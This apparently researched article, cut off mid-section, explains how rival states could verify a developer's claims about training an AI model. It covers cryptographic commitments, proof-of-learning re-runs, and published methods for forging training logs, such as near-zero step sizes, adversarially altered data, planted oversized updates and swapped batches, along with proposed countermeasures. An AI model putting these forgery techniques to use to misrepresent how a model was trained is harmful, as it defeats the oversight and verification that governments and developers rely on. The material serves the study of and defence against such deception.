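# Verifying how a rival's AI model was trained

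## What a claim about training says, and what checking it requires

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it made a model: which data it used, what it trained the model to do and how much computing power it used. So far this is more a research programme than a practice. It matters most between parties that do not trust each other, and the usual example is two rival states.

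Suppose state A tells state B that it trained its newest model on public text, licensed books and scientific papers, and left out all code for breaking into computers. A also says that it trained the model first to predict text, then to answer questions correctly and refuse dangerous requests, and that it stayed under the limit both states had accepted, 10²⁶ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. At typical efficiency, about 30,000 of the AI chips that Nvidia was selling in 2023 would take three months to perform that many.) B has good reason to want proof, because if B has held back its own development and A is lying, B has fallen behind for nothing.

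No two states have signed such an agreement, though drafts exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting how large training runs may be, and they made verification central to the plan because the members would not trust one another. The obvious precedent is nuclear. As Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on their configuration and how long they run, and since 1970 a treaty and an international inspectorate have policed their use. An AI inspector has less to look at, because training for a harmless purpose and training for a harmful one need the same chips and may differ only in code and data, which are files that anybody can edit or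 backdate.

### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model is, for the most part, a very long list of numbers, its weights, which fix how it responds to any input. Training usually starts from random weights. The developer's computers take a small portion of the data, a batch, run it through the model and work out a score, such as the size of the model's prediction errors. The score that training pushes the model to improve is its objective. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would improve the score, and the computers shift every weight slightly in that direction. This is one gradient step. When the score is an error L, the rule in its simplest form is

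wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ)

where wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, ∇L for the slope of the error and η for the step size.

A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts y as w times x, with w = 2, and the batch holds one example, x = 1 and y = 3. The squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. Its slope with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from 2 to 2.2 and brings the prediction closer to 3. A large run updates billions of weights at once in this way, repeating the step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

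The final weights therefore depend on everything that went into training: the data, the order of the batches, the settings and the random starting numbers. Someone with all of these could in principle repeat the run and get nearly the same weights. They could also repeat only part of it, because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at particular moments during training. Each stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints, called a segment, has a known start and end. The training transcript is the full log of the run, including the data in order, code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints.

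Most large models go through several kinds of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A transcript of reinforcement learning has to include those attempts and their scores, since they are part of the training data. A claim that covers only pre-training, which usually uses most of the data, can leave out the stages aimed most directly at shaping behaviour.

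### Fixing a record without showing it

A would rather not give B the transcript, but it can still commit to one version of it by using a cryptographic hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. Under the common function SHA-256, for example, the fingerprint of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

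A fingerprint lets the prover, the party that trained the model and makes claims about it, commit to a file before revealing it. The prover sends the file's fingerprint to the verifier, the party that checks those claims. Months later, the prover reveals the file, and the verifier hashes it and checks that the result matches the fingerprint. If the contents are easy to guess, such as "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash every candidate and find the match before the file is revealed. To prevent this, the prover adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals that number only when revealing the file.

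A training transcript may contain millions of items, and the prover will want to reveal as few as it can. Suppose there are only four checkpoints, C1 to C4. The prover hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, and hashes h12 and h34 together to get the Merkle root. This root is a single fingerprint for the whole collection, and the prover sends only that. If the verifier later asks for C3, the prover supplies C3 along with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes C3 to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and checks that the result matches the root. The verifier has then seen C3 but only fingerprints of the other three checkpoints. With a million items, the prover would need to supply only about twenty fingerprints for each item it reveals.

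This check works largely because the verifier picks the items at random after it has received the root, when the prover can no longer change them. If one item in a hundred is false and the verifier opens 300, the chance that it misses every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, provided the verifier can recognise a false item on sight. With the same sample, it would almost certainly miss a single false item among a million. A commitment also fixes a file's contents without showing that they are true, so a prover can commit to an invented log as easily as to a real one.

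### Three claims that sound like one

A's statement to B contains three claims: that the declared procedure produced these weights, that no other training took place, and that a system trained this way will behave in a certain way. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often infer one from another.

To show that the procedure produced the weights, A needs the transcript and B needs a way to test it. In Shavit's design, the prover stores the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, while the chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Prover and verifier then jointly establish, with high probability, that retraining from the transcript would have led to the logged snapshot and that no other valid transcript could have. The last condition is demanding, but without it, if two different histories could end in the same weights, A would show the innocent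 one. A transcript that passed could show the total compute, whether the text included code for cyberattacks, the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, and how the finished model performs on agreed tests. Rules could combine these facts. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on code generation must stay below performance Y on benchmark Z.

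Even an honest transcript records only one run. To show that no other training took place, A needs evidence from outside the transcript about what chips it has and what they were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, bases its whole framework on this division between declared and undeclared uses of compute. It separates the undeclared side into two tasks: accounting for the use of known data centres, and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

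Some training will escape any such count. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that monitoring needs, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. A training run small enough to fit on those chips and ordinary consumer hardware can go unseen. Baker and colleagues likewise consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Fine-tuning can need far less. So A could truthfully declare the original run, then copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on attack code in a building that B doesn't know about.

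B presumably cares most about how the system will behave, and evidence about that has to include tests of the model itself and a well-founded account of how training shapes behavior. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if a verifier has established that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scores below Y on a particular risk test, somebody still has to work out separately whether those technical rules address the original worry. Shavit made a similar point about capabilities in 2023, writing that extrapolations from the scale of training could not reliably predict what a model would be able to do. A model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across situations, including untested ones, are even harder to predict. Verified provenance does help in one modest way, since B needs to know that the model it is testing is the one A trained.

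### A prover that can afford to cheat

How strong the evidence must be depends on who is trying to fake it. Shavit borrows a term from cryptography and treats the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Under this assumption, the verifier only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, rather than make cheating impossible. Open refusal can also count against the prover. Baker and colleagues observe that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and an AI agreement could work the same way.

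A state can use government hackers to defeat verification, and Shavit expects attacks on hardware, software and the supply chain. It will also guard its weights and data closely, because a rival with the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and the data and code reveal methods that may have taken years to develop. Inspection gives B a chance to steal these, so A has its own reasons to fear B. The common answer is to limit what the verifier learns. A Substack essay, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes an arrangement in which the parties agree on a small set of checkable claims and withhold everything else, including weights, training data and customer data. The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already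 prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or data.

Most protocols for proving that training took place were originally designed for milder opponents. Some were meant for ownership disputes, in which two companies claim the same model. The company that trained it can produce its training log, while the one that stole the weights would have to forge one. Others were meant for outsourced training, in which a customer pays a cloud company to train a model and wants to know that it did the work. In both settings the cheat wants to avoid the expense of training, so a protocol is good enough if forging a log costs at least as much as honest training would.

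A protocol can be sound for its intended purpose and still fail between rivals. Making cheating expensive is a poor defence against a state, because A really did train its model and would gladly spend twice the money to conceal one ingredient. The secrecy requirements also differ. A cloud company's customer usually supplied the data and will receive the weights anyway, whereas B is supposed to see neither. The customer also doesn't mind what else the company trains on its machines, but that may be all B wants to know.

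### The position at the end of 2026

Existing law relies heavily on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and relies on the developer to calculate the total and notify the authorities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that oversight bodies in the EU, the United States and China conduct audits but rely on developers to document and report on their own systems. It adds that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

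Nothing in the terms reported from the US-China summits of September and November 2026 would let either country check how the other trains its models. Presidents Trump and Xi ended the September meeting, in Washington, without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). They did agree to a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026; Chinese state agency Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but conceded that they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents also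 agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A treaty that did so is probably some way off. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years to produce layered expert and diplomatic channels rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also says Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). B's inspectors might therefore have trouble finding the right counterpart.

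Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study of what the two countries could check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways of verifying them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They find that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

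Earlier assessments were more hopeful. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware alone. According to the report, verifying rules on AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues wrote the same month that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with relatively little preparation, though how well they work depends on the loyalty of the people involved and their skill at lying. They thought that security features in chips, and devices that tap the cables between chips or measure their power use, could give stronger evidence, but that a determined state could probably get around them until much more research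 and construction had been done.

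## Re-running parts of a logged training run, and how such proofs were forged

The most direct way to test a training transcript is to repeat the training it records and check whether the same weights result. For a large model, that would take the verifier months and about as many chips as the prover used. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the verifier re-run only selected segments. They designed their protocol for ownership disputes and outsourced training, not for verification between rival states, but most later schemes and attacks start from it.

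### What the prover logs and the verifier re-runs

During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. For each step, it also logs which examples were in the batch, a fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the step size and the exact update rule. After the run, it encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the dated signature. This prevents anyone who copies the log from claiming to have filed it first. The prover can keep the training data until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the fingerprints already commit the prover to that data.

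The verifier first checks the starting weights. Otherwise, a cheat could take somebody else's finished model, train it for a few more steps and present the result as a complete run that happened to start from good weights. Jia and colleagues therefore accept only two kinds of start: random numbers from a declared distribution, which a standard statistical test can check, or an earlier model with its own proof-of-learning. In their experiments, one network's weights stopped passing as random after seven training steps on average, and another's after a single step. If A had fine-tuned its model from an older one, B would also need the older model's log, and so on back to a random start.

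Next the verifier loads a logged checkpoint, Wₜ, and performs the following k steps on its own machine, using the logged batches and settings. It then has weights of its own, W′ₜ₊ₖ, to compare with the logged Wₜ₊ₖ, and it accepts the segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ

Here d, the reproduction error, is the distance between the two sets of weights, usually measured in a straight line. The tolerance is δ. Suppose a model has two weights, logged as 2.200 and 0.500, and the re-run produces 2.203 and 0.496. The differences are 0.003 and 0.004, so the distance is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01, the segment would pass.

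### Why an honest re-run doesn't match

δ could be zero if computers did exact arithmetic, but they round, and the rounded result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip adds huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and its software often picks the order by running quick speed trials beforehand, which is called auto-tuning. The choice can vary with the chip, the software and whatever else the machine is doing at the time.

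Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how large these errors are. They trained four networks, the smallest with 1,601 weights and the largest with 5.7 million, and re-ran each logged step ten times. The size of the network and of the batch made little difference, while number format and hardware mattered more. These are their largest errors for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each batch:

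| How the step was run and re-run | Largest reproduction error |
|---|---|
| Normal settings, same type of chip | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Normal settings, different chip | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning off, same type of chip | 0 |
| Auto-tuning off, different chip | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Low-precision numbers (the bfloat16 format) | about 10⁻⁵ |

Suliman and colleagues discuss an argument by Baluta and others that a verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should tolerate no error at all, since any mismatch must then mean cheating. They agree that this is possible but think it unrealistic as a general rule, because the verifier often won't have the original hardware. If it set δ at 10⁻⁸ because that is the error it sees on its own machine, it could reject an honest log from a different one. So B would need to know which chips A used and get the same kind, or run its checks on A's chips.

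Errors also build up from step to step. Jia and colleagues measured them relative to the distance between two networks of the same design trained separately on the same data, so an error of 1 means that the re-run's weights are as far from the original's as a separately trained network's would be. They trained ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10. The run had 200 epochs (full passes through the data) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights and with the same batches gave an error of 0.955, while re-running single steps from the logged checkpoints gave about 0.001. The tolerance has to be above the largest error that an honest re-run produces but below 1, and only short segments keep that error far enough below 1.

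They also tried switching their software to deterministic operations. The error over the full run fell only to 0.57, training slowed down and the network lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. For the larger ResNet-50, the error didn't fall at all. The exact matches that Suliman and colleagues got with newer software are therefore a real advance, but their networks were small, and a frontier run spreads its sums over thousands of chips.

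### Who pays, and what the verifier sees

Changing k mostly trades storage for the prover against computation for the verifier. Developers commonly save a checkpoint once per epoch anyway, so logging at that rate adds no storage, and honest errors still stay well below 1. But each segment is then a whole epoch long, so a verifier that checks one segment per epoch has to re-run the entire training. If the prover instead saves a checkpoint after every step, checking one step per epoch means re-running only 200 of the 78,000 steps, but the prover has to keep 78,000 copies of the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, those copies would fill about 16 petabytes. A state could buy the disks, though writing 200 gigabytes after every step would probably slow the run.

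Re-running also reveals training data, because the verifier needs the actual data for each segment it checks. By Jia and colleagues' formula, even the light check of 200 single steps would show the verifier about 40 per cent of the training images. With segments of 100 steps, it would see practically all of them. A court settling a dispute over a stolen model may be able to accept that, but A would not.

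### Which segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, the verifier re-runs q of them at random, and a false segment always fails. The chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^q

If f is 1 per cent and q is 300, the chance of detection is about 95 per cent, as in the earlier example. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, the same 300 checks have only a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to re-run 9,500 segments for a 95 per cent chance. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose a largely invented log, but not to find one doctored stretch in a genuine run.

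Jia and colleagues tried a forgery that random checks would probably miss. The forger trains a new network briefly, jumps to the stolen weights, and then trains honestly from there for one more epoch. Every step in the log is genuine except the jump. A verifier that re-ran 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. They therefore had the verifier sort the updates in each epoch by size and re-run the Q largest. The jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated networks, far larger than any honest update, so even Q = 1 exposed it.

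They admitted that a forger who knows Q can add Q real but oversized updates to each epoch, and the verifier will spend its effort on those. They suggested a larger Q, additional random checks, or regular tests of the model's performance, which oversized updates would probably damage. The rule is also poorly suited to B's worry. If A wanted to hide a little training on attack code, those updates need not be larger than their neighbours, so the rule would not select them for checking.

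### Data fitted to invented checkpoints

The protocol's security rested on the claim that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training. Jia and colleagues supported this claim with experiments and a conjecture that training is hard to run backwards, but they did not prove it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced a counterexample the same year in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They made up the checkpoints first, then altered training images until a re-run from each checkpoint landed close enough to the next one. The method comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misread them.

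Their first version trained normally for a while and then used altered images to cover the remaining distance to the stolen weights. It failed, with a reproduction error on CIFAR-10 roughly eight times that of honest training for about the same computing time. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later offered a reason: a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of 270,000 fractional ones, so altering images can produce only a tiny share of the updates a forger might want.

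The versions that worked had a much easier requirement for the images. Zhang and colleagues placed the invented checkpoints so close together that neighbours differed by less than the tolerance, then altered the images just enough that training on them would hardly move the weights. The verifier's re-run therefore stayed near where it began, which was also near the next checkpoint. The flaw is in the acceptance test itself, which measures only the distance between two end points and so can accept a re-run that hardly changes the weights as a short training step.

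The forgeries worked only when the number of invented steps was within a certain range. Too few steps produced larger errors than an honest log, and too many took longer to forge than training did. On CIFAR-10, the basic version worked with 1,000 to 4,000 steps, compared with 78,000 in the honest run. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of picture instead of ten, the range was only 1,300 to 1,700. A faster variant widened the ranges to 1,000 to 6,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 to 4,000 on CIFAR-100. Forging still took less time than training when the forger had the weakest of four chips and the honest trainer had the strongest. It also worked with images the honest trainer had never used.

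The upper limits matter little for a state, since they mark only the point at which forging takes more resources than training. The lower limits still apply, but A can meet them by inventing more steps.

Zhang and colleagues considered two fixes. The verifier could tighten the tolerance late in training, when the errors from re-running honest training shrink, but the forger could move the late checkpoints closer together in response. Alternatively, the prover could supply a cryptographic proof of the whole computation. They thought this was sound but would require an overwhelming amount of computation.

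### Cheaper forgeries

Fang and colleagues, who included several of the designers of proof-of-learning, found the attack weaker than it looked because it needed a loose tolerance. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance δ of 0.1, so a re-run could miss the logged result by up to a tenth of the distance between unrelated networks. The verifier sets both the segment length and the tolerance. When Fang and colleagues cut both by a factor of ten, the attack no longer worked.

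That rescued the protocol only briefly, because the team then found a faster way to exploit the same flaw. Zhang's forger had to alter images so that training barely moved the weights, which took considerable computation. A forger can get the same effect, whatever the data, by declaring a step size very close to zero. The checkpoints can then lie on a straight line from a random start to the finished model, and the forger does no training. This attack ran more than forty times faster than Zhang's in every setting the team tried.

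They tested it against the most thorough verifier possible, one that re-runs every segment, with δ at 0.008, and the forged log passed. The sampling formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it, and none of these did. Repeatedly lowering a fixed δ wouldn't solve the problem either, because the verifier would begin to reject honest steps while the forger made its steps smaller still. The acceptance test has no rule against step sizes like these, though an inspector who read the log might well question them.

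Fang and colleagues also carried out the attack that the designers of the largest-update rule had feared. In each epoch, the forger planted Q genuine, oversized updates and invented the rest. With Q set to 5, the verifier picked the planted updates every time. The attack works because the prover can influence which updates the verifier checks. If the verifier instead chooses at random after the prover has committed to the log, and five of 390 updates are real, a single check will land on an invented one about 99% of the time. The verifier still needs a tolerance tight enough to reject the invented updates.

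### A tolerance that shrinks with the update

For this Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that depends on the size of the step. Write g for the logged update, meaning the change in the weights from one checkpoint to the next, and g′ for the update that the verifier gets by re-running. The segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where the double bars stand for length and α is a number that the verifier picks. Suppose the logged update has length 0.004 and the re-run, because of its minute step size, produces one of length 0.0001. The two differ by at most 0.0041, so a fixed tolerance of 0.008 lets the segment through. With α = 1, the new tolerance is 0.0001 and the difference is at least 0.0039, so the segment fails.

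The rule also limits how much g and g′ can differ in direction. Drawn from the same point, they form two sides of a triangle whose third side is their difference. With α = 1, the third side must be the shortest, so the angle between g and g′ must be less than 60 degrees. A re-run that differs by a larger angle will fail, however short the step. This makes sense as a test of noise, because rounding errors that regularly turned updates around would stop training from working.

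In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the new tolerance rejected both the near-zero-step forgery and Zhang's. It also accepted a network trained honestly with a step size a hundred times smaller than usual, in all five runs. The tolerance is still loose, since a logged update can differ from the re-run by almost its own length and pass. It also can't catch forgery in segments that the verifier never re-runs. Fang and colleagues presented it as a first step and didn't guarantee that it was impossible to evade.

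### Why nobody can yet prove such a scheme secure

A guarantee would require facts about training that nobody has established, including those needed to set the tolerance. Fang and colleagues proved that for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it, and that for any limit on the share of forged steps accepted, there is a largest. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance meets both requirements. The proof doesn't give either value. To find them, the verifier would need an exact account of how rounding noise affects the weights at each stage of training, on the particular chips and software used.

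Checking part of the log is as good as checking all of it only if a false segment anywhere else would make at least one of the checked segments false too. Choosing such segments requires knowing which updates the training run needed to reach its end point. According to Fang and colleagues, optimisation researchers have worked extensively on similar questions without settling them. Choosing segments at random avoids this problem, but it catches a false segment only with some probability.

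The hardest gap to close is that a forger could produce a log in which every step is genuine. This is easy for simple models whose error has a single lowest point, because every complete run ends at the same weights. Deep networks have many low points, and separate runs end far apart. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, varying only the random starts and the order of the data, the finished networks were about 71 units apart, while the weights of each had a length of about 55. They couldn't rule out that somebody who already knows the finished weights could find a valid route to them that takes little computation.

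They tried several ways to move a network toward the target. Starting from fresh weights, they tested every example in the training set and found none that moved the network closer. Artificial data tended to work against the training objective. A custom update rule did bring the network steadily closer, but it was still far from the target after as much computing as honest training uses. They concluded that no working method exists at present, but that progress in learning theory might produce one.

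When A and B are states, B needs to know whether A could produce a valid, innocent-looking training history for the same weights with all the resources it could commit. The experiments covered only forgeries that took no more resources than honest training, so they don't answer that question.

In the meantime, Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on cryptography, in particular by having the prover commit to all the training data before the verifier chooses which segments to check. A forger then has to fabricate data for the whole log instead of only the batches the verifier requests. This takes more work, but a prover can still invent the complete log after training and commit to it all at once.

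### The same weights from a different dataset

Most of these attacks concern stolen models, but A would more likely have real weights and checkpoints and lie about the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed how such a lie could work in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying how a company could prove to a person that it had removed their records from a model.

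Each gradient step uses only the average slope over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-weight model from earlier, with w = 2, a batch with the examples x = 1, y = 3 and x = 1, y = 0 has slopes of −2 and 4, which average 1. A second batch, with x = 1, y = 2 and x = 1, y = 1, has slopes of 0 and 2, which also average 1. The two batches have no examples in common, but they move the weight to the same value. A prover who trained on the first could therefore log the second, and a re-run would match the log.

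In a real network, the match has to hold for every weight at once. Thudi and colleagues looked for near matches by drawing many random batches from the permitted data and keeping the one whose update came closest. They concluded that even a complete log can't formally prove that certain data played no part in training. The company's claim to have removed somebody's records can therefore rest only on an audit of the procedure it used. This is also a problem for B, because "we used no attack code" is a claim that certain data played no part in training.

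The swap fools a verifier only if the near matches are close enough, so Suliman and colleagues compared the errors it produced with the honest errors they had measured. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one in both the standard 32-bit format and the 16-bit float16, and about 100 times in the coarser bfloat16. A verifier that had measured its own noise and set δ accordingly would have caught all of these swaps.

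Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier, because the other examples outweigh it. The errors then ranged from about ten times the honest level to nearly 100,000 times. They were smallest for examples that the network had already learned well, which contribute little to the average, and larger early in training. The larger early errors help the verifier, because an example normally appears once per epoch and the forger has to hide it every time, including in the early epochs. With bfloat16 and one replacement in a batch of 100, however, some errors were no larger than honest noise. This weakness matters because developers of large models commonly train in low-precision formats like bfloat16.

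A forged batch whose gradient exactly matched the logged one would pass even a check with zero tolerance. Suliman and colleagues showed that for simple networks there can be infinitely many batches with the same gradient, but almost all consist of impossible data, such as images with fractional or negative pixel values. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a usable one would take an impractical amount of computation. Dataset forging is possible in principle, but a careful verifier with suitable hardware can detect the methods published so far.

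All of these forgers rewrite the log after training, but a prover who plans ahead may not have to. Thudi and colleagues point to work by Shumailov and others, who found that choosing the order of the training examples can teach a network behaviour that isn't in the data. A log of such a run would be accurate in every detail and would pass any re-run, unless the two sides had fixed the random seeds in advance so that the prover couldn't choose the order.

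### What a secure scheme would need

By 2025, researchers in this field had repeatedly proposed tests because they seemed reasonable, only for others to break them with simple ideas. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by first working out which forgeries are possible. They also broke another scheme, which checks only statistics of the checkpoints and never the data. That scheme treats small gaps between neighbouring checkpoints as one sign of honesty, but in their test the largest gap was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forged one.

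They sort forgeries by what the forger falsifies. Some falsify the training procedure, for example by adding a hidden term that pulls the weights toward the stolen model, or by using the near-zero steps described above. Others falsify the data, or supply checkpoints for which no suitable data exists. In an honest run, only the data moves the weights away from their starting point, so the checkpoints carry a lot of information about the data. They carry less if something else moved the weights. Chang and colleagues proved a version of this for falsified procedures, under certain assumptions, and derived a requirement from it that an honest log should make it possible to reconstruct data that both reproduces the checkpoints and resembles real data.

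Their scheme does this without the verifier seeing the training data. For each log, the verifier starts with a small set of artificial images and adjusts them until training on them follows the logged checkpoints. It then trains three new networks on those images and tests them on real pictures. The verifier judges the log with the highest average accuracy to be the honest one. Across three network designs and two datasets, the honest log beat all seven forged ones when the verifier used the largest set of artificial images (500 or 1,000, depending on the dataset). The margin was sometimes small, and in the closest case the honest log's accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, the forgery sometimes won.

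The scheme checks a log without handing over the data, which would suit A and B, but it depends on the setting it was designed for. It picks the better of two or more competing logs, and B would have only A's, with no honest log to compare it with. The proof also assumes that a forger wants to spend less than an honest trainer. And if A did train its model but removed one ingredient from the log, the log would still contain nearly all the information about the data, so the artificial images would probably look fine.

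Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation will pick the right log. That would need a separate, strict proof. They also list applying the scheme to large language models as unfinished work. Reconstruction would take a lot of computation because these models have so many weights, and most existing reconstruction methods were designed for images and don't directly apply.

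## Testing which data produced the weights

If A trained its model, it can easily prove that it did the work. But B also wants to know whether A trained on attack code and then deleted that code from the log. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They sought a protocol that would let a prover convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Shavit's earlier plan for monitoring chips depended on such a test but did not supply one.

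By their definition, a valid protocol must, with high probability, accept an honest prover and reject any prover that reports a dataset other than the one it trained on, however much computing power that prover can feasibly use. This standard is stricter than the one proof-of-learning had to meet.

The protocol has to meet two conditions, uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the prover can't find a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same weights, even given a long time to search. Without further rules, the prover can easily violate this by declaring that the finished weights were its random starting point and that no training followed. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect when the logged checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data.

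Nobody has proved that a practical protocol meets both conditions. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Choi and colleagues instead required a protocol to defeat four specific attacks, because the theory of deep learning is too undeveloped to support a guarantee against every adversary. They also wanted the checks to require little computation, since a government that re-ran all the training would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. As with other random checks, a dataset with only a few false items will almost certainly pass.

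### A seed computed from the dataset

Many of the known forgeries work because the prover can choose the starting weights, the order of the data, or the data itself after seeing the weights. Choi and colleagues take away most of this freedom by computing the random seed, s, from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The prover picks r, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order stay out of training as a held-out set, so the prover can't pick that set by hand. The verifier can recompute s from the items' fingerprints alone.

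Changing even one comma in one document gives A a different seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different data order. Suppose A trained on a dataset that included attack code and now wants to present the same dataset without it. The cleaned dataset produces a different seed, which won't match A's existing checkpoints. A would need to find an innocent dataset that produces the original starting weights and data order, and if the hash function works as it should, A can find one only by guessing.

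The seed also makes it hard to craft data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. A would need to know the weights when the model sees that data, but they depend on the order of the training data, which depends on the data itself. Items that pushed almost any weights in the same direction would avoid this problem, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make them.

Fixing the order also limits what A can teach a model through the order alone. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports this kind of teaching in a further experiment. A can still choose the random number r from about 4.3 billion possible values. In a run of 18 segments, roughly seven of those values would put seven documents of A's choosing all in the last segment. B could prevent this by supplying r itself after A has committed to the data.

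A could also keep an innocent dataset and its order, and search for random starting weights from which honest training would end at the weights A already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary networks. The units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Rearranging the units in the starting weights rearranges the final weights in the same way, and every arrangement is equally likely, so the chance of landing near one particular set of weights is tiny. The argument depends on the rearranged weights lying far apart, and it doesn't hold for simple linear models.

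Choi's scheme doesn't look difficult to implement. The training software for *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of open language models, computes the data order from a seed during training, and the released code can list the documents that went into any checkpoint. A developer following the scheme would have to derive that seed from the data.

### The trace of recent data

The seed is useful only if B can check that training followed the order it gives. Re-running would show this, but B can't afford to re-run every segment. The cheaper test relies on the fact that a language model briefly fits text it has just trained on better than text it has never seen. For an item d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

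M(d, W) = (average error on held-out data) − (error on d)

and then measure how much it rises over segment i:

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

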